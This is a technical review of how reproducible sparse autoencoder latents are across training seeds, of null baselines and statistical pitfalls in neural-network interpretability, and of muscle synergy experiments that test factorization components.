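Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how reliably each latent reappears when an autoencoder is retrained. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and 64 active at a time, and again changed only the initial weights. For each latent in one autoencoder, the anchor, they counted how many of the other 95 had a latent whose decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own.

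If a latent has a match in 71 of the 95 runs, its estimated reappearance probability is 71/95, or 0.75, with a standard error of about 0.04. With only two runs to compare, chance would have determined whether the same latent counted as shared or unshared.

The average over all latents was also about 0.75, but the distribution had a peak at each end. Gerasimov and colleagues call a latent stable if its probability is at least 0.95 (91 or more matches) and unstable if it is at most 0.05 (4 or fewer). About 52% were stable, 10% were unstable, and 38% were in between, including more than a thousand latents between 0.90 and 0.95. Another table in the paper gives 45% stable and 8% unstable for the same layer and dictionary size, so these shares are approximate.

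With longer training, the share of unstable latents fell, then levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. On a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable latents disappeared, although automatic descriptions of the latents could still score well.

The design of the autoencoder matters too. Gerasimov and colleagues compared five designs on the same layer, and these are the versions with similar numbers of active latents:

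| Design | Active latents | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ReLU with sparsity penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.7% | 52.3% |

HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several levels of sparsity. In this table, better reconstruction goes with lower stability. This also holds within TopK, where increasing the number of active latents from 32 to 80 raised explained variance from 0.862 to 0.902 and the unstable share from 5% to 12%. But the trade-off isn't strict, since a JumpReLU autoencoder with 93 active latents also reached 0.902 with only 4% unstable.

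Paulo and Belrose likewise found ReLU autoencoders more consistent than TopK ones, but Song and colleagues found the reverse on Pythia-160M. TopK and BatchTopK were the most consistent in their tests, with an average matched cosine of about 0.80 for TopK. The average covers every latent, and the ReLU autoencoders had many rarely active latents that matched poorly and lowered their average. Song and colleagues also tuned each design for consistency. The disagreement may therefore come more from how each group trained its autoencoders and counted rare latents than from the designs themselves.

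### What unstable latents contribute

Stable latents in GPT-2 were active on an average of 0.44% of tokens, and unstable ones on 0.18%. To compensate for this difference, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones. They measured the loss of explained variance, then put the reconstruction without those latents back into GPT-2 and measured how much worse the model predicted the next token. Removing stable latents did much more damage than removing unstable ones, which had little effect on either measure.

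Stable and unstable latents also respond to different things. Typical descriptions of unstable latents are "the substring 'Tro' at the start of words" and "words ending in the substring '-el'". Descriptions of stable latents include the phrase "so as to" and reflexive pronouns. The word "substring" appears in 39% of the descriptions of unstable latents and 11% of the descriptions of stable latents.

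This is reassuring for anyone studying what a network mostly does, but less so for someone looking for a rare feature. The tests average over ordinary web text, and a latent that matters a great deal in one unusual situation would hardly affect that average.

### A shared plane with different axes

An unstable latent may be missing from other runs, or those runs may have divided the same region of activation space differently. Suppose a layer represents hue as a position on a circle, with activations spread evenly around it. Latents in a sparse autoencoder can't have negative strengths, so it needs at least three of them to cover the plane. One run might place them at 0°, 120° and 240°, and another at 60°, 180° and 300°.

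Both sets reproduce every point on the circle exactly, with at most two latents active. For the point at 30°, the first run activates its 0° latent at 1.15 and its 120° latent at 0.58, while the second activates its 60° latent at 1.15 and its 300° latent at 0.58. Every other rotation gives the same error and the same total activation over the whole circle, so training does not favor any of them. No latent in the first run has a cosine above 0.5 with any latent in the second, yet both sets span the same plane. ICA also cannot determine the rotation when the sources are a sine and a cosine wave of the same frequency.

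Gerasimov and colleagues checked that this can happen in training. They built 100 synthetic features in 32 dimensions, 80 in general directions and 20 confined to one plane. The latents for the 80 reappeared in nearly every run and matched the true features. The latents for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the subspace they spanned was much more similar between runs than expected by chance.

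The latents that almost never reappear after retraining must share a space with more than two dimensions. In a plane, if we rotate the three hue latents at random, each still has a match above the 0.7 cutoff about 76% of the time. In 20 dimensions, for example, two random directions exceed that cutoff only about once in 5,000 tries.

In GPT-2, the unstable latents did occupy a large space. Their effective rank, a measure of how many dimensions a set of directions uses, was about 450 to 500 out of 768, compared with 620 for equally large sets of stable latents. The main subspace of one run's unstable latents also fitted those of other runs accurately, but this is weak evidence by itself, because even a random 500-dimensional subspace captures 65% of the squared length of a random direction. More convincingly, Gerasimov and colleagues trained a classifier to recognize one run's unstable latents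 from their directions, and it did about as well on other runs, with an F1 of around 0.7. The unstable latents therefore tend to lie in the same region across runs. The researchers don't claim that every unstable latent comes from an arbitrary choice of axes.

### More data, same scores, different latents

Ghosh and colleagues trained BatchTopK autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B with 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference trained on 500 million. Under Paulo and Belrose's strict rule, 2.2% of latents matched the reference at 5 million tokens, 16.9% at 25 million and 28.9% at 50 million.

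The usual scores barely changed. Loss recovered measures how much of its ability to predict the next token the model keeps when the reconstruction replaces the real activations. Even at 5 million tokens, it was within 0.007 of the reference on average. At 50 million, only one of eight standard scores differed significantly, though a test on just four pairs of autoencoders could have missed moderate differences. A researcher who looked only at these scores would conclude that 50 million tokens were enough, although 71% of the latents lacked a strict match in the reference.

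Ghosh and colleagues don't report a second 500-million-token run from another seed, so we can't tell how close 28.9% is to the best possible agreement. The runs may also have started from the same weights. The paper describes three matched pairs from a ReLU autoencoder, and in two of them both latents have the same index number, which would be very unlikely if each run had its own random start. With different starts, agreement would probably be lower.

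### Is there a right dictionary to agree on?

Song and colleagues argue that researchers should report consistency as routinely as reconstruction error. If the latents change with every run, researchers have to relabel them each time and can't build on a circuit that another group described in terms of its own latents. In their tests, consistent directions also had consistent meanings. They had a language model rate the similarity of matched latents' descriptions from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine above 0.58 averaged 8.3, while the worst-matched pairs averaged 1.7.

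Low agreement between runs doesn't always mean the features are wrong. Song and colleagues trained autoencoders with 160 latents on data built from 80 synthetic features. The match with the true features was 0.95, but the match between runs was only 0.77. The first score depends only on the 80 best latents, whereas the second also includes the 80 spare ones, which each run can use differently.

Leask and colleagues doubt that there is a single right dictionary, based on experiments with dictionaries of different sizes. They added latents from a larger autoencoder to a smaller one, one at a time. Some lowered the reconstruction error because they captured information the smaller dictionary had missed. Others raised it because they repeated information it already had. Some of these repeats resembled several of the smaller dictionary's latents at once. For example, a small dictionary might have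 three latents for colors and three for shapes, while a larger one has nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square", because the sparsity penalty favors latents for combinations.

Leask and colleagues also trained a second autoencoder on the decoder directions of the first. It split a latent for "Einstein" into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". This shows that the direction has interpretable parts, but not that GPT-2 computes with the parts instead of the whole. The results on size are a bigger problem for the idea that one dictionary is correct. Even if every seed gave the same 16,384 latents, a dictionary of 32,768 might divide the same activations differently, and agreement between seeds couldn't show which size to use.

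Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that we should expect instability when a concept has several dimensions. In Llama 3.1 8B, they found days of the week arranged in a cycle, and ages, temperatures and colours on other curved shapes. When they moved an activation gradually from "Wednesday" to "Thursday", the probabilities of the model's answers changed smoothly, so the shape affects behaviour. An autoencoder can represent such a shape with a few latents that span the space containing it, or with many latents that each cover a small stretch of it. Either way, many sets of latents work equally well, as in the hue example. Bhalla and colleagues found that real autoencoders mix the two strategies, and they propose looking for groups of latents that tend to be active together or to exclude one another.

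This account fits the geometry that Gerasimov and colleagues found, but it less obviously fits what the unstable latents respond to. It suggests that latents for dates, colours and quantities should be among the least stable, but the typical unstable latent responds to a fragment of a word. Spelling may have its own many-dimensional representation, but neither paper shows this. Paulo and Belrose instead attribute the instability to local optima. If they are right, better training might find one best dictionary.

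### Remedies and their costs

An archetypal autoencoder ties its directions to representative points derived from the training data, which gives each run less freedom. Its developers tested it on vision models. When Gerasimov and colleagues tried it on text, they couldn't get competitive reconstruction. They also gave more weight to errors along low-variance directions, which reduced instability but made reconstruction substantially worse.

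Pooling latents from many runs worked better. Gerasimov and colleagues removed near-duplicates from the pool and started a new autoencoder from the 16,384 latents that reappeared most often. After brief further training on about 2 million tokens, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary autoencoder. Its sparse-probing score rose from 0.656 to 0.673 and its score for automatic descriptions from 0.818 to 0.850, while SCR and TPP fell slightly. The main drawback is having to train several autoencoders to get one. The method also drops latents that rarely reappear, some of which may be useful, since part of the pooled dictionary moved back towards less stable directions during the further training.

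Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added a penalty on the squared size of the weights:

$$\lambda_w\left(\lVert W^{\text{enc}}\rVert_2^2+\lVert W^{\text{dec}}\rVert_2^2\right).$$

Their decoder directions had a fixed length of 1, so the penalty affected only the encoder. On Pythia-70M, the share of live latents that three seeds had in common rose from under 2% to about 35%, but roughly 90% of the latents died. With 40 active at a time, 1,699 of 16,384 survived, so the number of shared latents rose from at most about 330 to around 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that the penalty mostly selects a smaller dictionary, and that an ordinary autoencoder of that size would learn similar features, but they didn't run that comparison.

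They also report that steering, which means adding a latent's direction to the activations to change the output, succeeded 13.0% of the time instead of 6.3%. However, this counts only latents with a valid description, and 115 of the 300 they sampled from the penalized autoencoder had none. If we count those as failures, the success rate is 8.0%, a much smaller improvement.

### What an ICASSO-style analysis would add

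A reappearance probability records whether a match passes the cutoff, but not how close the match is. Suppose four latents, instead of three, divide the hue plane evenly. If retraining rotates them all by any angle, each original latent still has a match within 45°, a cosine of at least 0.707. Every latent then has a reappearance probability of 1, even though the axes are arbitrary. ICASSO's cluster scores would show the difference. With many runs at random angles, the four clusters would score about 0.81, compared with nearly 1 for a latent that returns in the same direction each time.

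ICASSO can also resample the data. Training each run on a different random set of documents would reveal latents that reflect a quirk of one corpus, such as a notice copied across thousands of web pages. Drawing whole documents, or even whole websites, would be best, for the same reason that EEG researchers should draw whole trials.

The number of latents makes it hard to cluster them across runs. EleutherAI needed eight hours and over 300 gigabytes of memory to match two dictionaries of 131,000 latents one to one. The 96 runs on GPT-2 contain about 1.6 million latents, which form more than a trillion pairs, so clustering them would require a fast approximate nearest-neighbour search.

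A small policy network would need less compute for this, but it adds a second seed, the one used to train the policy. To test the autoencoder, an experimenter should freeze one policy, vary the autoencoder's seed and resample whole episodes, because neighbouring moments in a game are nearly identical. Retraining the policy as well tests whether different policies learn the same features. The experimenter can't use cosines for that comparison, since each policy has its own activation space, but can show both policies the same observations and compare when their latents are active.

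## Analyses that find structure where there is none

In 2009, Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found voxels whose signal seemed to follow the task. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* attributes the result to a missing correction for multiple comparisons. An fMRI analysis tests each voxel separately, so if a scan contains 8,000 voxels of pure noise, about eight will pass a threshold of p < 0.001. The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests, so to limit the chance of any false positive to 5%, each voxel would have to reach about p < 0.000006.

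The paper deliberately makes the same mistake with BERT, a language model, using randomized weights. It correlates the principal components of each layer's activations with whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative. Some correlations pass p < 0.05, and a correction removes them. But a classifier trained on the activations also predicts sentiment better than chance on held-out sentences, and this is probably not a fluke. A random network scrambles its input without erasing it, so its activations still depend on whether the sentence contained "awful", and the classifier can use that information even though BERT has learned nothing.

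### Waves from smooth data

*Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023) discusses Maxwell Shinn's finding that PCA returns oscillating components from signals that are merely smooth, or that are copies of one signal shifted in time. This artifact is unrelated to the number of tests.

The reason is in the covariance matrix. Suppose that the covariance between two moments depends only on the number of steps $d$ between them, and call it $c_d$. The principal components are the patterns that this matrix only rescales. If we multiply the matrix by the wave $\cos(\omega t)$, the contributions from $d$ steps earlier and $d$ steps later add up to

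$$c_d\cos(\omega(t-d))+c_d\cos(\omega(t+d))=2c_d\cos(\omega d)\cos(\omega t).$$

Multiplying a sine wave by the covariance matrix gives the same wave times a constant, so every sine wave is a component regardless of what produced the data. This is exact if the end of the recording joins up with the beginning, and approximate for a long recording. Let $c_k$ be the covariance between time points $k$ steps apart. If $c_0=1$, $c_1=0.5$ and the rest are zero, the constant for a wave of frequency $\omega$ is $1+\cos\omega$, which is largest for the slowest waves. PCA ranks components by this constant, so smooth data give slow waves first. *Spaghetti's Shadows are Spirali-Shaped* makes the same argument in terms of convolution.

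Konstantin (2012) drew 50 random levels, held each for five steps, and made 1,000 copies of the resulting signal, each with a random shift. PCA on these copies returned sine and cosine waves, although nothing in the data oscillates. Plotting a sine component against a cosine component of the same frequency gives a circle, which is easy to mistake for rotating activity.

PCA also finds structure in a random walk in many dimensions. Plotted over time, the first component is half a cosine wave and accounts for $6/\pi^2$, or 61%, of the variance. The second is a full wave and accounts for another 15%. Since $\cos 2\theta=2\cos^2\theta-1$, plotting the second against the first gives a parabola. *The purposeful drunkard* applies this to transformers, where each layer adds an update to what earlier layers stored. Even if the updates were random, a PCA plot of the activations from layer to layer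 would show a smooth curve. A comment on *The purposeful drunkard* adds that the curve can still be informative, because if a process develops in stages, the parabola's turning point tends to fall at the midpoint of its development, which may not be the midpoint in time.

Researchers can test whether a wave or rotation is more than a product of smoothness by comparing the real data with surrogate data. Shuffling individual time points makes a poor surrogate because it destroys the smoothness along with any oscillation, so the real data will look more structured whether or not it oscillates. In 2017, Gamaleldin Elsayed and John Cunningham proposed a better surrogate, an artificial recording that keeps the real one's averages and its correlations across times, neurons and experimental conditions but is otherwise random. If the surrogates rotate as much as the real recording, those simpler statistics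 are enough to explain the rotation. This check is especially useful for methods designed to look for rotations, such as jPCA, which can find them where none exist, according to Dyer and Kording.

### Nonsense correlations

In 2021, the neuroscientist Guido Meijer found that about 70% of neurons in recordings from the mouse brain correlated with the price of cryptocurrency. The Transmitter's *Nonsense correlations and how to avoid them* explains that he meant this as satire. Many of the correlations survived a Bonferroni correction, because it adjusts for the number of tests and the flaw was in each individual test.

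Ordinary significance tests treat every time step as an independent observation. Suppose that two unrelated series both change slowly, so that within each series, values one step apart have a correlation of 0.9, values two steps apart 0.81, and so on. Over 200 steps, the correlation between the two series has a standard deviation of about 0.22, as if there were only 21 independent steps. The ordinary test uses 0.07, the value for 200 independent steps, and counts any correlation beyond 0.14 in either direction as significant, so it gives a false positive about half the time.

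Harris (2020), in *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience*, simulated ten slowly drifting neurons and an unrelated behavioural variable over 200 trials. A regression on the ten neurons predicted the variable well, and the result was significant by the standard F-test in all 1,000 simulations. Cross-validation could fail too, because a held-out trial usually has neighbours in the training set that share its drift.

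Harris defines a correlation between time series as a relationship that holds when we repeat the experiment, and compares several tests based on this idea.

- **Pseudosessions.** If the experimenter generated one variable at random, a computer can generate many more versions by the same rule. The test asks whether neural activity predicts the real version better than the made-up ones. It is the only one of these tests that can establish cause.
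- **Session swaps.** For variables the experimenter doesn't control, such as running speed, the test compares the neural activity of one session with the behaviour of another. Five sessions can be paired up in 120 ways, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/120, or 0.008.
- **Linear shifts.** With only one session, the test takes the middle part of one series and slides the other past it. With 19 shifts in each direction, the strict version requires the unshifted match to beat all 38 others. It gave false positives in under 3% of Harris's simulations, and detected a real relationship in 89% to 100%. At least one series must be stationary, meaning that it has no consistent trend from the beginning of a session to the end.

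*A Shift Test for Independence in Generic Time Series* (Harris, 2020) points out that shifting also works for categories and events, where methods that remove the drift from each series may not be available. An agent's actions are categories, and an autoencoder latent is mostly zero with occasional bursts of activity, so shifting seems suited to both.

A common variant, the wrap-around shift, moves the part that slides off the end back to the beginning. *False positive control in time series coincidence detection* (2025) uses it to test whether events in two series, such as the spikes of two neurons, tend to coincide. When series have trends, this kind of shift can make unrelated series appear related. If two unrelated series both rise steadily, their correlation is 1. Every wrap-around shift lowers it, to −0.5 for a shift of half the recording, so the test gives the strongest possible evidence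 of a relationship. After a linear shift the correlation is still 1, so the test correctly finds no evidence of a relationship. In Harris's simulations, wrap-around shifts were among the methods that could produce nonsense correlations.

### Recordings of agents

Many variables change slowly during a rollout, the record of an agent playing an episode. The score rises, the clock runs down, and the agent moves from room to room. A latent that grows stronger during an episode will therefore correlate with all of them. *Statistical suggestions for mech interp research and beyond* advises interpretability researchers that independence is the one statistical assumption they can't relax. Suppose we have 50 episodes of 200 steps and want to know whether a latent follows the colour of the door, which stays the same throughout an episode. We have only 50 independent observations of door colour, so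 the threshold for a significant correlation is 0.28. If we treated the 10,000 steps as independent, a correlation of 0.02 would look significant.

Both of Harris's stronger tests are easy to run on an agent. The experimenter usually controls the simulator, so they can choose the door's colour at random in each episode and compare the latent's correlation with the real colours to its correlation with other randomly generated colours. For variables that depend on the agent, such as its score, the experimenter can pair the latent's activity in one episode with the score in another, step by step. If all episodes follow much the same course, the swapped pairs will also correlate, so the test shows whether the latent follows the score in a particular episode beyond what the step number would predict.

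Episode swaps don't control for a third variable that changes within the episode. The 6502 transistors that seemed tuned to pixel brightness probably followed the stage of the game. If the stages come at different times in different runs, the correlation between transistors and brightness would still pass a swap test. Randomizing the brightness would reveal the mistake.

### Autoencoders trained on untrained transformers

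Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, looked for a dead salmon among language models. They trained TopK autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on four altered versions of each:

- the model as it was before training;
- a model with every weight replaced by random noise of the same mean and variance as the trained weights;
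- the same, but with the trained vectors for individual tokens left in place;
- the trained model with fresh noise in place of each token's vector, so that the same word looks different every time. This was the control, since there should be nothing to interpret.

In a version of the describe-and-predict test, a language model judged whether highlighted words activated each of 100 latents from each autoencoder. The control scored near chance. The three untrained or randomized versions scored much closer to the trained model than to the control, and reconstruction scores showed a similar pattern. The gap between the trained model and these three versions was larger for the smallest models, which fits an earlier finding that these scores separate trained from random one-layer transformers.

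Heap and colleagues used entropy to compare how widely latents in trained and randomized models spread their activity over different tokens. A latent that responds to a single token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as we would expect if latents there respond to more abstract properties. In the randomized models it stayed lower, and many latents responded to only one or a few tokens. High entropy alone doesn't show that latents are abstract, though, because the noise control had high entropy throughout.

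One explanation for interpretable latents in a random network is that the network passes on structure from its input. If the input is a sum of sparse features, $x=Dz$, then multiplying it by any matrix $W$ gives $Wx=(WD)z$, which changes the features' directions but not their sparse strengths $z$. Another is that random layers make their input look sparser. In toy experiments, Heap and colleagues passed both sparse data and Gaussian noise through a small random network, and autoencoders could describe the two outputs almost equally sparsely. They found some evidence for each explanation and left open which matters more in transformers.

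Older methods have failed in a similar way. Saliency maps are meant to highlight the parts of an image that matter most to a network's decision. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) describes tests in which many of these methods produced nearly the same map after experimenters randomized the network's weights. The maps often resembled the output of a simple edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all. They looked convincing because people also notice edges.

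A random transformer differs from the dead salmon, however, because it does respond differently to different words, whereas the salmon's brain had no response to the photographs. A latent for the word "short" correctly describes the transformer's activations, but it would be a mistake to conclude that training put the latent there. Heap and colleagues say that autoencoders may capture more in trained models than in random ones, and other measures support this. For example, when Gerasimov and colleagues randomized GPT-2, most of the latents that reliably reappear on retraining were lost.

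### Autoencoders with frozen random parts

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and randomized part of the autoencoder instead. One version keeps the decoder directions at their random starting values while the encoder learns. Another freezes the encoder and trains the decoder. The third, called soft-frozen, lets each decoder direction move but keeps its cosine similarity with its starting value at 0.8 or above. If the usual scores measured how well an autoencoder has learned a network's features, these versions should do much worse than a fully trained one.

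In the headline comparison, the best frozen version scored 0.87 against 0.90 for automated interpretation, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing with one latent, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts in the RAVEL test. But the best version was not the same one each time. These are the results for BatchTopK on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, using the best random start for each version:

| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
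|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

No frozen version comes close to the trained autoencoder on every measure. When probes use five latents, even the best frozen version makes about a third more errors than the trained autoencoder. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama 3 8B, the trained autoencoder was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for one-latent probing and 20 of 30 for editing. Each version had only three seeds, so the remaining comparisons are weak evidence that the scores are equal.

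The soft-frozen version is also less random than it may seem. Let $r$ be a latent's starting direction and $f$ a feature perpendicular to it. The direction $0.8r+0.6f$ stays within the limit, a cosine of at least 0.8 with $r$, and has a cosine of 0.6 with the feature. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a soft-frozen latent has practically no chance of reaching a given feature exactly, but a latent that gets partway there has still learned something. Tightening the limit to 0.95 lowers the possible cosine to 0.31, yet the editing score fell only to 0.681, which is harder to attribute to partial learning.

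The fully frozen versions are cleaner controls, but each tests only half of an autoencoder. Probing depends on when latents are active, which the encoder determines, so it is not surprising that a frozen decoder with a trained encoder can do well. The frozen encoder's score of 0.638 is more informative. Its latents respond to random directions, but there are 73,728 of them, so for almost any concept, some will track it to a degree.

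All this discredits the scores more than the latents. Korznikov and colleagues call their work a critique of evaluation and "not a verdict against SAEs". If a test gives trained and frozen versions the same score, we can't use it to judge either. Chanin's audit also found independent faults in several of the same tests. But anyone who believed in a set of latents because they scored 0.90 for interpretability now needs another reason. Results from a new design or a new test should clearly exceed those of the frozen versions.

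### Choosing a null system

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that researchers should treat every explanation of a network as a statistical estimate and test it against an explicit alternative. Such alternatives are unusually easy to build for networks. Researchers can randomize all the weights or just one block of layers, rotate a layer's activations at random, or use a checkpoint from partway through training. Each alternative tests a different claim. Randomizing one block tests whether that block matters. A random rotation preserves every distance and angle between activations but changes what each unit does, so it can test a claim that single units are special, but not the directions an autoencoder finds, because those rotate with the data.

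The paper also sorts failures into four kinds, and only some of them call for a null system.

1. **Estimation error** includes missing corrections like the salmon's, and standard statistics can deal with it.
2. **Misspecification** means that even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly. Four distinct clusters, for instance, can't describe a transformer that keeps track of the probabilities of four states.
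3. **Non-identifiability** is the problem with the sets of latents that divide up the hue circle at different angles.
4. **A mismatch between measurement and claim** occurs when, for example, someone reads sentiment from a random BERT's activations and says that BERT computes it. Null systems are most useful here.

The paper describes non-identifiability as the deepest problem and distinguishes two sources of it. Probes and autoencoders face underspecification, where the data allow too many answers, so the analysis has to restrict which answers count. Ablations need more targeted interventions because of overdetermination, where several pathways can each produce the behaviour on their own. Comparing the trained network with a random one helps with neither problem, since the two can differ in ways that many incompatible dictionaries describe equally well.

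### Knockoffs

A researcher who wants to know which of thousands of latents relate to one concept faces the salmon's problem again. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, addresses it with knockoffs, a method from statistics that gives every latent its own null. A knockoff is an artificial variable that has the same correlations with the other latents as the original does, but adds no information about the concept. The method fits a classifier to all the latents and knockoffs together, and compares the weight $\beta_j$ of each latent with the weight $\tilde\beta_j$ of its knockoff:

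$$W_j=|\beta_j|-|\tilde\beta_j|.$$

If latent $j$ adds nothing, it is interchangeable with its knockoff, and $W_j$ is as likely to be negative as positive. Let $N^+(t)$ be the number of latents that score $t$ or higher, and $N^-(t)$ the number that score $-t$ or lower. Then $N^-(t)$ is an estimate of how many of the $N^+(t)$ high scorers are useless. The method finds the smallest $t$ for which

$$1+N^-(t)\le q\,N^+(t),$$

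where $q$ is the acceptable share of false discoveries, and selects the high scorers. With $q=0.1$, 20 latents above $t$ are acceptable if at most one is below $-t$.

Enkhbayar applied this to an autoencoder for Pythia-70M, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews. At $q=0.1$, the method selected 129 of the 512 most active latents as related to sentiment. The formula implies that at most 11 latents were below $-t$. The method guarantees only that the proportion of false selections would average at most 10% over many repetitions of the experiment, which doesn't support Enkhbayar's statement that at most 10% of these 129 are false.

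The guarantee also requires the knockoffs to match the latents' joint distribution. Enkhbayar drew them from a Gaussian, so they are often negative and almost never exactly zero, whereas latents are never negative and often zero. The true error rate could therefore differ from 10%.

Enkhbayar concludes that the other 75% of the latents "represent noise or spurious correlations". This doesn't follow, because the method can leave out a latent for other reasons. A latent for legal language or past-tense verbs should be useless for predicting whether a reviewer liked a film. The method would be right to leave it out, but it may still be a good feature. Another latent may be left out because a selected latent already supplies the same information about sentiment, or because its relationship to sentiment is too weak to detect in 4,096 sentences. Enkhbayar also describes the latents with the most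 negative $W_j$ as misleading, but useless latents produce negative values by chance, and the method relies on this.

A selected latent might still not be a sentiment feature. A latent for horror films would pass the test if reviewers in the sample disliked horror films. The test is based only on activations and labels, so it can't show whether Pythia uses the latent.

### What each null rules out

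A component that beats one of these nulls needs an explanation other than the one the null represents. It can still be a blend of two sources, since a blend contains real structure from both.

| Null | Explanation it rules out | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Correction for the number of tests | A lucky result among many | Time steps that aren't independent |
| Surrogates with the same averages and correlations | Smoothness and simple correlations alone | A pattern the system doesn't use |
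| Linear time shifts | Slow drift in two unrelated series | A third variable that drives both |
| Episode swaps | The typical course of an episode | A third variable within each episode |
| Randomized network weights | Structure already in the input or architecture | Other, equally good descriptions of what the network learned |
| Autoencoders with frozen parts | A score that partly random latents can reach | Latents that are better than random but wrong |
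| Knockoffs | Chance associations with a label, up to the chosen rate | A latent that only accompanies the concept |

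## Muscle synergies: testing components by what is hard to learn

If the nervous system builds movements from the components that NMF finds in muscle recordings, some new tasks should be much harder to learn than others. Researchers have used this prediction to test components they can't check against a known truth.

### Muscles that work in groups

The arm has more muscles than it needs to push the hand in any one direction, so many combinations of muscle activity produce the same force. According to the muscle synergy hypothesis, the nervous system simplifies the choice by activating muscles in fixed groups, called synergies, and adjusting only how strongly it drives each group. The most direct evidence comes from animal experiments in which stimulating different groups of motor neurons at once produced the sum of the movements each group produced alone (cited in Barradas, Kutch and colleagues,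 2019, *When 90% of the variance is not enough*).

In people, the evidence comes mostly from electromyography (EMG), which records the electrical activity of muscles, usually through the skin. In the model $X\approx WH$, each row of $X$ is now a muscle, each column of $W$ is a synergy, and the matching row of $H$ is its strength over time. Researchers commonly choose the smallest number of synergies that explains at least 90% of the variance. Barradas and colleagues needed three to five synergies for ten arm muscles.

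In 2006, Matthew Tresch, Vincent Cheung and Andrea d'Avella compared factorization methods on simulated muscle data with known synergies. PCA generally did worst, while NMF, ICA and factor analysis did about equally well. So the methods can recover synergies that exist. But they may also return convincing ones when the nervous system has none.

Kutch and Valero-Cuevas (2012), in *Challenges and New Approaches to Proving the Existence of Muscle Synergies*, used cadavers and computer models to show how muscle recordings can contain a few shared patterns even when nothing coordinates the muscles. Suppose ten muscles cross two joints. The two joint angles determine all ten muscle lengths, so for small movements the changes in length lie on a plane in ten-dimensional space. If each muscle independently resists stretching, the recordings will show a few shared patterns.

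*The neural origin of muscle synergies* replies that newborns already have a few basic patterns of muscle activity for walking, and that toddlers mostly add new patterns to these. This fits a neural origin but doesn't rule out a mechanical one, because a toddler also has a different body from a newborn and does different things with it.

The synergies also depend on which muscles the experimenter records. Steele, Tresch and Perreault (2013), in *The number and choice of muscles impact the results of muscle synergy analyses*, simulated the activity of every muscle in a computer model of the arm and found that analysing different subsets changed the results. High explained variance is also easier to reach with few muscles, since five synergies can reproduce any recording of five muscles exactly. According to *Toward Robust and Reliable Muscle Synergy Analysis*, studies of the arm have typically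 recorded 8 to 19 muscles, and surface electrodes can't reach small or deep ones.

### Virtual surgery

*Modularity for Sensorimotor Control* proposed an intervention instead. A controller that works through synergies should adapt faster to changes it can overcome by recombining them than to changes that require new ones. A controller that sets each muscle separately should adapt equally fast to both. Denise Berger, d'Avella and colleagues tested this in 2013. *A modular architecture for trial-by-trial learning of redundant muscle activity patterns* (Dal'Bello, Berger and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure and reproduces the main results.

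1. A participant pushes in different directions without moving the arm, and the force moves a cursor to one of eight targets. Electrodes record the muscles.
2. A regression estimates how much force each muscle contributes and in which direction, $f=Fm$, where $m$ lists the muscles' activity. NMF finds the synergies.
3. The computer switches the cursor from the measured force to the force that $F$ predicts from muscle activity.
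4. The computer then changes the mapping to $f=FTm$, where $T$ is a rotation. The effect is as if a surgeon had reattached several tendons.
5. The participant practises with the new mapping for 36 rounds of eight targets, or 288 trials.

A cursor that moves only left and right shows the two kinds of surgery. Muscles 1 and 2 push it right and muscles 3 and 4 push it left, so $F=(1,1,-1,-1)$. One synergy activates muscles 1 and 2 equally, and the other does the same for muscles 3 and 4. Changing the mapping to $(-1,-1,1,1)$ is a compatible surgery because the participant only has to swap the synergies. Changing it to $(1,-1,1,-1)$ is an incompatible surgery because the muscles within each synergy cancel out, so no combination of the two synergies moves the cursor, even though muscle 1 alone still pushes it right and muscle 2 alone pushes it left.

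In the real experiment, the cursor moved in two dimensions. The old synergies could still push it in every direction after a compatible surgery, but only along a single line after an incompatible one.

On average across eight participants, aiming errors fell more slowly after incompatible surgeries than after compatible ones. The original synergies also became worse at reproducing participants' muscle activity, which suggests that they were finding new patterns. When the normal mapping returned, participants made larger errors after compatible surgeries, a common sign of adaptation. Berger and colleagues concluded that the results were direct evidence for modular control.

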